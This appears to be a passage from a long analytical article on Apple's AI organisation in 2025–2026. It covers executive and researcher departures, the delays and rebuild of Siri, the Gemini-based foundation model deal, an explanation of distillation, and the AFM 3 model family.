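Apple kept Johny Srouji, the executive who built its chip division. On 6 December 2025 Gurman reported that Srouji had recently told Cook he was "seriously considering leaving", and had told colleagues he would join another company if he left. Cook was offering him a large pay package and the prospect of more responsibility. Some executives had suggested making Srouji chief technology officer, but that would probably have required Apple to promote John Ternus, then its head of hardware engineering, to chief executive.

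Two days later Srouji told his staff in a memo that he loved his job and did not "plan on leaving anytime soon", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Apple Chip Chief Tells Staff He’s Not Leaving ‘Anytime Soon’* (2025). The longtime Apple writer John Gruber took the memo as proof that Bloomberg had been wrong. In Daring Fireball's *Johny Srouji, in Memo Responding to Gurman Report* (2025), he allowed that Srouji might have raised the matter with Cook earlier and settled it before the story ran. But he thought it more likely, though he offered no evidence, that the source was aligned with a competitor, probably Meta, that wanted to unsettle Apple's employees.

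On 20 April 2026, Apple named Srouji chief hardware officer and added Ternus's hardware engineering group to his own (Apple, 2026). Bloomberg published a fuller account the next day, which NDTV ran as *Apple's New CEO Will Need To Stave Off Exodus Of Top Talent*. According to this account, Srouji had told colleagues he was burned out, and Cook had offered him a "massive new compensation package" and the bigger job, but the job had to wait until Apple was ready to name Ternus as the next chief executive.

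Srouji's promotion makes Gruber's dismissal look too confident. In December Gurman had described a larger role for Srouji that depended on Ternus's promotion, and four months later Apple announced both. Srouji's memo also did not deny that he had talked to Cook about leaving. Still, Apple has never confirmed those talks or the pay package, the second account came from the same news organisation as the first, and Apple might have promoted its chip chief anyway. Srouji also took a job under a new chief executive, although some people at Apple had said in December that he would prefer not to work under one.

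Apple could not easily repeat this for the AFM team, because it had only one position as its second most powerful executive and had given it to Srouji. The nearest equivalent for a model builder might have been the chance to build the models behind Siri, but Apple had just given much of that work to Google.

Srouji's case also suggests that an anonymous report that someone may leave can be accurate when it appears even if the person stays, because the employer can respond. Sources may want to influence the outcome, since a rival benefits when Apple's staff feel unsettled and an executive who is negotiating benefits when the employer is worried.

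The five moves in the January story had already happened, so they were easier to check. Bloomberg's claim that resentment over the Google agreement drove many people out is harder to check, as the Srouji report was, because it concerns what people were thinking.

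## Siri's delays and the changes of management

Work on Siri had gone badly, which may be part of the reason some of Apple's AI staff were open to large offers from Meta. When Bloomberg's story appeared, almost 20 months had passed since Apple announced the personalised Siri, and in that time the company had replaced the heads of both Siri and AI.

### What Apple showed in June 2024

On 10 June 2024, Apple (2024) said the new Siri would recognise what was on the screen, so when a friend texted a new address, the user could say, "Add this address to his contact card." It would take hundreds of new actions in apps, such as sending someone the photos from Saturday's barbecue. It would also use personal information to answer questions like "When is Mom's flight landing?"

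The flight question is hard because the software has to work out who Mom is, find her flight details in a text or an email, and check them against live flight data. Apple planned to store a semantic index on the device, which would let Siri search personal data by meaning rather than by exact words. Siri would then act on what it found through app intents, which are actions that an app's developer makes available to the system.

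Accounts differ on how much of this existed at the time. In an interview a year later (Ulanoff, 2025, *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*), Craig Federighi said that a first version was working shortly before the announcement and that Apple had been confident of releasing it by December 2024, or by spring at the latest. A former employee told The Information that members of the Siri team had never seen working versions of the demonstrated features. The only new feature active on test devices, according to that person, was a colourful ribbon around the edge of the screen (9to5Mac, *This is how Apple’s big Siri shake-up happened, per report*). Bloomberg reported that Apple had a "barely working prototype".

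These accounts can be reconciled, because a small group can have a prototype that most of the team never sees. Apple then promoted the features as a main reason to buy the iPhone 16, although a prototype that few people had tried was a weak basis for an advertising campaign.

### The postponement of March 2025

Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that bugs had pushed the release from April to May. On 7 March Apple delayed the release again, saying the features would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected to release them "in the coming year", according to Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025). Apple also took down a video advert for them. It had already released custom emoji, writing help, image generation and a link to ChatGPT, but Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* pointed out that the missing features had generated the most excitement.

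A few days later, Robby Walker, who ran Siri under the AI chief John Giannandrea, addressed the team at an all-hands meeting. People who knew what was said told Bloomberg that he called the delays "ugly" and said the features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time (The Edge Malaysia, *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes*, 2025).

A success rate like that can occur even when each part works fairly well. As a hypothetical example, suppose a request takes four steps and any error spoils the result. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole request succeeds about 81% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 66% of the time. A system that performs well in a demonstration can therefore still be too unreliable to release.

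Competing priorities also contributed to the delay. Walker told the team that Apple had other software and hardware commitments, some of which might now be more urgent than the postponed features. Including those features in the following year's software release was only a target.

At Apple's developer conference that June, Federighi said the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). Apple then confirmed to journalists that "in the coming year" meant 2026. Apple had therefore not missed its revised public target when the five departures became known in January 2026. The reports of trouble in testing came in February, and Apple released the rebuilt assistant to the public in September.

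### Why Apple abandoned the first architecture

Federighi told Ulanoff that Apple had been working on two designs. The conference videos showed the first, V1. For months afterwards, engineers extended it to more apps and tried to improve its searches, but Federighi said Apple could "push and push and push" on V1 without meeting its own standards or its customers' expectations. In the spring of 2025, Apple moved to V2, which he called "a deeper end-to-end architecture".

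Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri that March, gave his own account in June 2026, after Apple (2026) had announced the rebuilt Siri AI. He described the first version as "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri", with tool calling added. It worked, but the team did not think it delivered the experience they wanted, so they chose a design that needed much more extensive changes, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*.

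Neither executive explained exactly what limited V1. Adding a language model to an older assistant is likely to cause problems where the two systems connect. Something has to decide which system handles each request, and a request that needs both can fail when one passes it to the other. Engineers can improve each system separately and still have those failures. A single design avoids that connection, which fits Federighi's description of V2 as "more homogeneous".

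The two men disagreed about how much of the old work survived. Federighi said V2 was not a fresh start, because V1 was "sort of half of the V2 architecture". Rockwell said the team "tore it to the ground, rebuilt it from the ground up". Apple had good reason to stress continuity in 2025, when it was defending a delay, but by 2026 it was selling a new product. The plan may also have changed, since Rockwell was describing a Siri built on models that Apple had developed with Google, under an agreement made half a year after Federighi spoke.

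In explaining the delay, Federighi stressed quality, while Rockwell stressed ambition. Walker's figures support Federighi, because a feature that fails up to a third of the time is not ready, however ambitious it is. TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) added that a company with Apple's experience could arguably have known from the start what a true AI assistant would require.

Former employees described a less orderly process. The Information reported in April 2025 that the Siri team had considered building two language models: Mini Mouse, a small one that would run on the phone and set alarms, and Mighty Mouse, a large one that would run in the cloud and do harder jobs, such as booking a car to the user's next meeting. Siri's leaders then decided on one large model for everything, which would have meant moving Siri's software into the cloud after Apple had moved most of it onto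 the device for privacy. More changes of direction followed. It is unclear how these plans relate to V1 and V2, but Federighi's account, in which Apple pursued one design until it reached its limits, probably leaves out a good deal of indecision.

### Siri passes from Giannandrea to Rockwell

In early 2025 Apple's senior executives met without Tim Cook to agree on what to tell him about fixing AI, according to a Bloomberg account summarised by PhoneArena. Giannandrea was present when the others concluded that Apple had a leadership problem in AI. Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset, volunteered to take charge. About ten years earlier he had drawn up a five-year plan to overhaul Siri, but Apple's leaders were not interested.

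Rockwell expected to replace Giannandrea as head of AI and report to Cook. Federighi insisted that Rockwell run only Siri and report to him, and got his way. 9to5Mac, summarising the same account, wrote that Cook was about to approve the plan at a retreat for Apple's leaders in March.

The change became known on 20 March 2025, less than two weeks after Apple announced the delay. Cook had "lost confidence" in Giannandrea's ability to "execute on product development", according to the Bloomberg report cited in MacRumors' *Vision Pro Creator Taking Over Siri After Apple Intelligence Setbacks*. Apple told its employees about the change but did not announce it publicly, so this explanation comes from Bloomberg, not Apple.

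In April, Rockwell demoted or replaced many of Siri's managers. Ranjit Desai, a longtime Vision Pro engineering leader, took over Siri engineering, and Olivier Gutknecht, also from the Vision Pro team, took over the user experience, according to MacRumors' *Siri Management Team Gets Overhaul After Apple Intelligence Failure*. The reorganisation also gave Stuart Bowers a larger role.

Later that month Apple prepared to move its robotics unit from Giannandrea to John Ternus's hardware engineering group. *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief* (Gurman, 2025) reported that Giannandrea had by then lost hundreds of engineers in a single year. The moves left his group with more time for the underlying models but also made the group look temporary, and people at Apple told Gurman that a breakup was becoming more likely.

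More than half a dozen former members of the group told The Information that its poor leadership was to blame. They singled out Walker, who they said lacked ambition and was too cautious about future versions of Siri. Engineers elsewhere at Apple had nicknamed the group "AIMLess", a play on its initials, AI/ML. Cook's decision to take Siri away from the group suggests that people still at Apple shared the criticism, although former employees may have grievances and Walker was probably right to be cautious about releasing unreliable features.

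### Three search leaders leave in about two months

After losing Siri, Walker ran Answers, Information and Knowledge, a team building an AI search system to compete with ChatGPT and Perplexity. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Walker would leave Apple the next month, after 12 years. Apple had "dramatically reduced" Walker's duties and staff over the preceding months, according to *Apple AI and Search Executive Robby Walker to Leave Company* (2025), Deccan Chronicle's reprint of the story. Frank Chu, another senior search executive, had left for Meta in August.

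Apple chose Ke Yang, who had joined the company in 2019, to replace Walker as head of the search team. (Ke Yang is not Yinfei Yang, one of the researchers in the January story.) On 15 October, only weeks later, Bloomberg's *Apple’s Head of ChatGPT-Like AI Search Effort to Leave for Meta* (2025) reported that Ke Yang was also leaving. Benoit Dupin, one of Giannandrea's deputies, then took over the team, according to The Decoder's *Apple's head of AI search Ke Yang joins Meta*.

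These departures mattered because the team was building Siri's ability to answer questions from the web. Apple was planning a major update for March 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources, and the team was central to it. The team changed leaders twice in the six months before that date.

### Giannandrea retires and Subramanya arrives

On 1 December 2025 Apple announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and that it had hired Amar Subramanya, who had been head of engineering for Google's Gemini Assistant, as vice president of AI. Subramanya took over models, research and safety. Apple divided the rest of Giannandrea's organisation between Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, and Eddy Cue, the head of services.

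Apple's press release thanked Giannandrea for building "a world-class team". Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) described a "fumbled entry into generative AI". Five days later, Gurman reported in *Apple rocked by executive departures* (2025) that Apple had begun to phase Giannandrea out in March. People familiar with the situation said that parting sooner would have amounted to publicly admitting a problem.

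AppleInsider saw the change as a restructuring rather than one person's failure. Apple had already moved Siri and robotics out of Giannandrea's group so that it could concentrate on the models, and this arrangement stayed in place after the leader changed. That is a fair reading of the organisation chart, and it is compatible with Bloomberg's report that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea, since Apple could have had both reasons.

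The changes of management most affected the AFM team, which builds Apple's models. In June 2025 the team reported to Ruoming Pang, who reported to Daphne Luong, who reported to Giannandrea. By January 2026, all three managers between the team and Cook had changed.

### How delay and reorganisation lead people to leave

Engineers want their work to reach users, partly because a successful product is good evidence of what they can do. The Information reported in April 2025 that the repeated technical changes had frustrated Siri staff and prompted some of them to leave, but it did not name anyone in the January story. Gurman similarly reported in December that Alan Dye, Apple's head of interface design, left partly because of a feeling that Apple was not keeping pace in AI.

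The explanation fits Bowers better than the four researchers. Bowers had spent most of a year on an assistant that Apple had not released, while the AFM team's models were already running on people's phones and its members could publish papers. Even for Bowers the explanation is only plausible, since someone who mainly wanted to see the new Siri released might have waited a few more months for the planned update.

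Employees can also lose a sponsor in a reorganisation, the senior person who hired them, argues for their budget and supports their promotion. Giannandrea had come from Google, like much of the AFM team. According to AppleInsider, The Information reported that some people expected several of the team's former Google employees to leave after he stepped down. The four researchers' exits became public two months after the announcement, which seems to fit that prediction about the group, but nobody has reported that any of the four left because of Giannandrea or Luong.

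A new manager may value different work or bring in trusted colleagues, as Rockwell did. Managers who lost their positions on the Siri team had reason to look elsewhere, but the reports of the overhaul do not link it to any resignation. The clearest sign of discomfort with a new boss is an April 2026 Bloomberg report that Rockwell had reservations about working under Federighi and had been weighing his options, though he was unlikely to leave before delivering the new Siri, according to 9to5Mac.

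In mid-2025, the AFM team no longer knew what its jobs would be, as Apple was developing one version of Siri on the team's models while considering another company's models instead. In his July article, Gurman linked these discussions to low morale but not directly to the engineers' plans to leave.

The circumstances alone reveal little about why Walker and Ke Yang left. Walker's job had shrunk, which looks like a reason to leave, but Bloomberg did not report it as the motive. Ke Yang left just after being promoted. Meta may have made an excellent offer, or a leading job in Giannandrea's organisation may not have seemed secure. Apple announced the organisation's breakup less than seven weeks after the news of Ke Yang's exit.

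Tilley wrote in *Why Apple Is Losing Ground in the AI Talent War* that Apple had meant a big reorganisation to help fix its AI problems, but that key researchers were leaving for rivals instead. According to the article's headline, the reason is "not just money". For the five people in the January story, the reporting supports the claim that the reorganisation failed to stop their departures, but not that it caused them.

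### Whether the departures caused the delay

The dates mostly rule out departures from the AFM team as the cause of Siri's delay. Apple postponed the features on 7 March 2025. Tom Gunter, one of Pang's deputies, left in June, and the news of Pang's move came on 7 July. By then Apple had also decided to abandon V1.

Apple had smaller losses earlier. The Financial Times counted about a dozen AI staff who left for rivals between January and early August 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Apple hit by string of departures in AI talent war*. They included Brandon McKinzie and Dian Ang Yap, two AFM engineers who had gone to OpenAI "in recent months". One or both could have left before the postponement, but losing two engineers from a team of 50 to 100 is unlikely to have delayed Siri by a year, especially when the problems that Federighi and Rockwell described were in the assistant's design.

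Resignations among Siri's own staff may have contributed to the first delay. The Information reported that technical changes, and the resignations they prompted, had jeopardized the release. In that account, though, indecision caused both the resignations and some of the lost time.

Apple had also lost important people well before 2025. According to iMore's *Apple in disarray amid reported AI and Siri team infighting*, Srinivasan Venkatachary, Steven Baker and Anand Shukla left to work on Google's language models because they thought Google was a better place for that work, even though Cook tried in person to keep them. Their absence may have weakened Apple when it began to build Apple Intelligence, but it would be at most a distant cause of the postponement, since Apple still believed in June 2024 that it could deliver the features within months.

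Later departures could have slowed the second attempt. Ke Yang left about five months before the planned March update, and Bowers left even closer to it. A new leader needs time to learn which problems are serious, and the search team had to start that process twice. But Apple was also replacing the models underneath Siri in the same period, so the effect of the departures is very hard to isolate.

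## The decision to build on Google's models

Apple's Mike Rockwell began evaluating other models to run Siri as soon as he took over the assistant in March 2025, according to Neowin's *Siri may soon rely on OpenAI or Anthropic*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next foundation models on Gemini. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the decision had driven many AI researchers out of Apple.

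### From Anthropic to Google

The search became public on 30 June 2025, when Bloomberg reported that Apple was considering models from Anthropic or OpenAI for a new Siri. Apple had asked both companies to train versions that it could test on its own cloud infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025). Apple had been planning to release a Siri built on its own models in 2026, according to Engadget's *Apple may power Siri with Anthropic or OpenAI models amid AI struggles*, so the AFM team stood to lose an existing project.

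Apple tested Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and Claude performed best, The Decoder reported. Rockwell and Craig Federighi were pushing for an outside model, while John Giannandrea, then still head of AI, wanted to develop everything in-house. Adrian Perica, Apple's head of corporate development, opened talks with Anthropic, but the two sides disagreed about money. Anthropic wanted a multibillion-dollar annual fee that would rise sharply each year, according to 9to5Mac (2025).

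According to a Financial Times report cited in *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to provide the models because it wanted to concentrate on its own devices. That may be true, but a company that did not win a contract has some reason to describe the outcome as its own choice.

By 5 November 2025 Apple was close to an agreement to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025). That is 400 times the size of the model Apple was then running on phones. Reuters' *Apple to use Google’s AI model to run new Siri* (2025), which summarises the Bloomberg report, says Apple saw Gemini as a stopgap until its own systems were ready.

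Anthropic's models would have cost $1.5 billion a year, according to another Bloomberg report cited in APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*. Apple could have afforded either. Its profit in the last quarter of 2025 was $42.1 billion, according to the transcript in Snell's *This is Tim* (2026), so $1 billion was a little more than two days' profit. Apple may still have objected to a fee that kept rising, since increases would have been harder to refuse once Siri depended on the supplier.

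### The January announcement and the price

In a two-paragraph joint statement on 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" under which Apple would base its next foundation models on "Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). The models would help power a more personalised Siri that year, and Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

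When analysts asked about the choice on 29 January, Tim Cook mostly repeated the statement. Apple had "basically determined" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for its models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026). He said of the terms that "we are not releasing the details of that", as quoted in iDrop News' *Apple Shatters Expectations with Record-Setting $143.8B Q1 2026*. The price of about $1 billion a year is therefore a reported figure, from before the companies had finished negotiating.

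Cook's explanation is a little hard to reconcile with the report that Claude had done best in Apple's tests. Google may have improved Gemini in the half year between the tests and the announcement. Apple may also have been judging everything Google could offer, including data centres and permission to train on Gemini's answers. That permission was probably very valuable, because AI companies' ordinary terms usually forbid customers from using a model's answers to build competing models.

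### What "based on Gemini" can mean

One company can base a model on another's in several ways. The simplest is to run the supplier's model under a new name. Another is to keep training a copy of the supplier's weights, which produces a different model derived directly from the original.

The buyer can also train a separate model, called the student, to imitate the supplier's model, called the teacher. This is known as distillation. In its basic form, the teacher generates answers to a large number of prompts, and the buyer trains the student on those answers. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, and the student can have a completely different design.

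A more thorough form uses the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "Add this address to his contact". Ordinary training data supplies one correct next word, "card". A teacher might give "card" a probability of 90%, "list" 6% and "page" 4%, which also tells the student which mistakes are nearly right. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for each possible next token x, and q(x) is the student's, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

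L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

This loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The method requires deeper access to the teacher and is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

Distillation is attractive to a company that needs small models because a student model can learn behaviour from its teacher that it probably would not have learned from raw text alone. The student is also much cheaper to run than its teacher. But it usually remains weaker overall, and the company needs a new teacher for another large improvement.

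### The five models of June 2026

Apple released most of what is known about the models on 8 June 2026, at its developer conference. In a research post that day, it described a family of five models. Four have names beginning with AFM 3, and the image model is called ADM 3.

| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion | General text and image understanding |
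| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable devices | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's own servers | Not published | Everyday requests too demanding for the device |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's own servers | Not published | Generating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia processors in Google's data centres | Not published | Complex reasoning, tasks that require using tools |

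Core Advanced needs recent hardware, such as an iPhone Air or iPhone 17 Pro, or a Mac with at least an M3 chip and 12 gigabytes of memory, according to *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, a thread on Apple's developer site.

Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, explained Google's role at a press talk after the keynote. Four of the models, all except Cloud Pro, were built for Apple's chips, trained on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). "Outputs" most naturally suggests distillation, but it could also cover Gemini's ratings of answers by Apple's models. Subramanya does not seem to have used the word distillation. The MacRumors reporter wrote the phrase "distillation-based, not a wholesale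 adoption of Gemini", but *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* later attributed it to Subramanya.

Google also supplied computing power. Apple kept its January promise that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Private Cloud Compute, but only by extending that system to Google's data centres. Apple had never before extended it to another company's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple controls the software there, and its devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

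Apple again did its pre-training on Google's TPU chips. It had already used them for the server model in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, so this was not a result of the agreement.

### Whether the finished models contain Gemini

Commentators disagreed about how much of Gemini remained in the result. AppleInsider (2026) called it "pure Apple technology and code", while 9to5Mac called Gemini the "backbone" of Apple's new AI efforts. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* was closer to Subramanya's position, describing the cloud models as Apple's own, refined with data from Google's.

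The companies' wording varies too. In its press release, Apple (2026) described the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". The research post of the same day credits Google but does not mention Gemini. Apple's security team wrote that the company had used "the technologies behind" Gemini, and NVIDIA described the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google". All of these descriptions are compatible with distillation, but most would also fit a model that started from Google's weights.

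Federighi gave the firmest denial at the press talk, telling reporters, "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none." He said Apple was using none of the Gemini app's code, no Google Search, and "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers". His statement rules out Siri being simply the Gemini app with a new look. But Apple could still be using a version of Gemini that Google made only for Apple, since that would not be a model Google deploys to its customers.

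In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) studied Core Advanced on a Mac without opening its files, measuring such things as memory, power and the way it counted text. He found that its tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before a model reads it, has the 262,144-entry vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models. He concluded that this was the only part of Google's contribution that he could measure from outside.

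A shared vocabulary would be expected if Apple had distilled a Google model by matching its probabilities, or if it had started from Google's weights. It does not prove either, since anyone can download Gemma's tokenizer. However, the shared vocabulary does make AppleInsider's description too strong, as does the presence of Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark on images that Apple's software generates.

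Apple most likely trained four of the models itself and used Gemini as a teacher or a grader. Subramanya said so on the record, and the models' designs are largely Apple's. But Apple also wrote that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, and it did not explain what that foundation was or who made it. It could be a set of weights, or just a common body of data and a shared training method.

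Cloud Pro is harder to classify. Subramanya described its quality as "similar to Gemini frontier models" but, in the published accounts, did not explain how Apple had trained it. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Apple and Google jointly built the platform Cloud Pro runs on. Cloud Pro is also the obvious candidate for the 1.2-trillion-parameter model that Bloomberg had reported. It might therefore be a customised Gemini, a model that Apple trained with Gemini's help, or something in between. Apple promised a technical report for later in the summer, which might have answered the question, but Simon noted on 25 October that the company had still not published a model card (a lab's standard description of a model) for Core Advanced.

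### The work that Apple's researchers kept and lost

The AFM team kept a good deal of technical work. The clearest example is Core Advanced, whose main idea came from a paper on "instruction-following pruning" that Apple's researchers submitted in January 2025, a year before the Google agreement.

At 16 bits per parameter, a 20-billion-parameter model takes up 40 gigabytes, several times a phone's working memory. Many large models contain groups of weights called experts and use only some of them for each token, but they normally keep all the experts in working memory so they can switch quickly. Apple instead keeps the experts in flash storage, which is plentiful but too slow for switching at every token. The model therefore selects a set of experts after reading the prompt, loads them into working memory, and changes the set only occasionally.

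Simon found that the file holding the experts takes up 4.95 gigabytes, or about 2 bits per parameter. Two seconds after a long request, the model and its safety filters were using 2.0 gibibytes of memory, compared with about 15 for an open model of the same class. Apple's model came last of four in his maths test, so saving memory may have made it less capable, although Apple advises developers not to use the model for maths.

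Apple's researchers improved the server model architecture they had introduced in 2025. Human graders at Apple preferred the new server model, AFM 3 Cloud, on 64.7% of text prompts and its predecessor on 8.7%. For the small on-device model, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. These are large gains, but they have several possible causes. Apple used far more computing power for pre-training, expanded its reinforcement learning and trained on Gemini's outputs. It has not published a comparison that separates the effects of these changes, so nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of the improvement came from Google.

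Apple also kept other parts of the system. A program called the System Orchestrator routes each request to a model, and a World Knowledge Service that Apple had been building for several years finds answers about current events. Most of this work is closer to product engineering than to what the four departing researchers had published.

The team lost the chance to build the strongest model behind Siri itself. Google trains the teacher model in this arrangement, and a researcher who wants to find out how to make a model more capable than any before it will learn less from training the student model. The team probably also lost some public credit, since much of the coverage treated Gemini as the reason Siri had improved. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) judged that even with Google's help, Apple's models were "vastly behind" those of the leading American labs.

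The researchers who left around January did so before the June announcements. At the time, Bloomberg was describing the coming versions of Siri as running on models developed by Google's team, which suggests a smaller role for Apple than the company later described. If staff had a similar impression, some may have expected to lose more than they did. They presumably knew more than the press, though, and the plan may have changed after they left.

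### How well outsourcing explains the exits

The best evidence for Bloomberg's claim is still the unhappiness that Gurman reported in mid-2025, before most of the exits. 9to5Mac reported that some members of the AFM team felt Apple was making them scapegoats for its slow progress, and The Decoder reported that they took the search for an outside model as a sign of little confidence in their work. These accounts and Neowin's all summarise Bloomberg's reporting, so they count as one piece of evidence. They are also about OpenAI and Anthropic, but a model builder would probably have felt much the same about Google.

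The timing is loosely consistent with the decision having pushed researchers out. Apple lost well over a dozen AI researchers between late July 2025 and the end of January 2026, and in the same period it went from considering outside models to signing an agreement for one. The joint statement came only 18 days before Bloomberg's story. Finding a job at another lab usually takes longer than that, so if the decision pushed people out, they must mostly have been reacting to what they had already heard inside Apple or read in the press. The same six months also came right after Meta's recruiting drive, so it is not possible to tell from the dates whether the decision or the recruiting drive led people to leave.

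All four researchers in the January story came from the team whose work Apple was partly outsourcing, as would be expected if the outsourcing had led them to leave. But Neowin described the same engineers as some of the most sought-after in the field, and rivals would have focused on recruiting them whatever Apple had decided about Siri. Bloomberg was also reporting specifically on AI departures, so its list would have contained mostly AI staff anyway.

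Apple also lost people from robotics and hardware, whose work Google was not taking over, so rivals could evidently hire from Apple even without the Google agreement. The agreement may still have affected model builders, who had a grievance that hardware engineers did not.

The group that maintains MLX, Apple's open-source software for running and training AI models, is a more useful comparison. According to 9to5Mac, the whole group nearly resigned in mid-2025 but stayed after Apple made counter-offers. The group worked in AI but did not build the models that Apple was thinking of replacing, so its near-departure suggests that pay and general discontent could bring a team to the point of leaving. Its decision to stay suggests that some of the AFM researchers might also have stayed for more money, though rivals were probably bidding much more for them.

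The departing employees' destinations only partly support the idea that they left to work on models their employer regarded as central. Haoxuan You and Zirui Wang joined labs that build their own leading models, and Yinfei Yang started a company to do the same, which fits that explanation. Bailin Wang went to work on recommendations, which fits less well. The explanation does not fit Stuart Bowers, since he worked on Siri itself and his boss, Rockwell, had pushed for outside models.

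A proper test would compare the AFM team's attrition rate before and after the decision with the rates in Apple's other AI groups, and account for the offers people received. Nobody has published those figures, so Bloomberg's claim in The Star goes further than the public evidence. Outsourcing probably contributed to some of the departures. An engineer with an offer worth several times their current pay needs a strong reason to refuse it, and building the models for the next Siri had been one of the better reasons Apple could give.

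### The two who joined Google DeepMind

Zirui Wang and Bowers left Apple for Google, which was supplying Apple's new models. Bloomberg did not say that the agreement caused their departures, nor did it report that either had worked with Google while at Apple or had met a future employer through such work.

The agreement could have made such moves easier. Engineers at the two companies had to work together, and anyone at Apple who took part would have seen how Google's teams operated and which projects were short of people. DeepMind might also have appealed to Zirui Wang because researchers there would train the more capable model.

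But people had been moving between Apple and Google in both directions for years before 2026, so Google would have been a natural destination for Zirui Wang and Bowers without any agreement. The agreement may even have made Google more cautious about hiring from Apple, because Google has some reason not to annoy a customer that reportedly pays it $1 billion a year.

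## How large the loss was

News reports named 22 people who left Apple's AI and Siri teams between June 2025 and January 2026, and 14 of them belonged to the AFM team. The loss was large for the AFM team, which had at most about 100 people, though small for a company of Apple's size. The 14 included three of the four people who had led work on the first Apple Intelligence models.

### The people who left

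Bloomberg broke most of these stories, and other outlets reprinted or summarised them. Tom Gunter left first, after eight years at Apple, according to AppleInsider. 9to5Mac's *Meta just poached two more AI researchers from Apple amid internal shakeup* describes him as one of the AFM team's most senior employees. Bowen Zhang, who worked on models that handle images as well as text, left on 25 July, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Star's *Apple loses fourth AI Researcher in a month to Meta’s superintelligence team* (2025).

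In August, the Financial Times also counted Brandon McKinzie, Dian Ang Yap, Liutong Zhou and Shuang Ma. AppleInsider repeated the count without exact dates, and some of the four may have left before June.

It is not always obvious who belonged to the AFM team. Frank Chu helped manage the large language models that run on Apple's servers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Loses Another Key AI Leader to Meta's Superintelligence Labs* (2025). But he was a deputy to Benoit Dupin, the head of AI infrastructure, as OODA Loop notes, so he worked on the models from outside the team. In the table, "not stated" means the news reports do not make the person's team clear.

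| Left or reported | Name | Work at Apple | AFM team | Destination | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Tom Gunter | Language models | Yes | A start-up, then Meta | 9to5Mac |
| July 2025 | Ruoming Pang | Head of the AFM team | Yes | Meta | Gurman |
| July 2025 | Mark Lee | Language models | Yes | Meta | 9to5Mac |
| July 2025 | Floris Weers | AI models | Yes | A start-up | The Star |
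| July 2025 | Bowen Zhang | Image and text models | Yes | Meta | The Star |
| By August 2025 | Brandon McKinzie, Dian Ang Yap | Foundation models | Yes | OpenAI | AppleInsider |
| By August 2025 | Liutong Zhou | Machine learning | Not stated | Cohere | AppleInsider |
| By August 2025 | Shuang Ma | AI research | Not stated | Meta | AppleInsider |
| August 2025 | Yun Zhu | AI models | Not stated | Meta | OODA Loop |
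| August 2025 | Frank Chu | Cloud infrastructure, training and search | No | Meta | MacRumors |
| September 2025 | Jian Zhang | Robotics research | No | Meta | The Japan Times |
| September 2025 | John Peebles, Nan Du | Language models | Yes | OpenAI | 9to5Mac |
| September 2025 | Zhao Meng | Language models | Yes | Anthropic | 9to5Mac |
| October 2025 | Robby Walker | AI search | No | Not stated | Gurman |
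| October 2025 | Ke Yang | AI search | No | Meta | Bloomberg |
| January 2026 | Yinfei Yang | Image and text models | Yes | Own start-up | The Star |
| January 2026 | Haoxuan You, Bailin Wang | AI models | Yes | Meta | The Star |
| January 2026 | Zirui Wang | AI models | Yes | Google DeepMind | The Star |
| January 2026 | Stuart Bowers | Siri | No | Google DeepMind | The Star |

Half of the 22 went to Meta and four to OpenAI. Meta confirmed that it had hired Jian Zhang, but reports of most of the other moves rely on unnamed sources.

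According to The American Bazaar, Jian Zhang led a small group of academics inside Apple's AI department, separate from the team developing robots as products. Mario Srouji had already left that group for Archer Aviation in April. In December Gurman reported "widespread departures" from Apple's robotics software team but gave no number, so the table probably understates the losses there.

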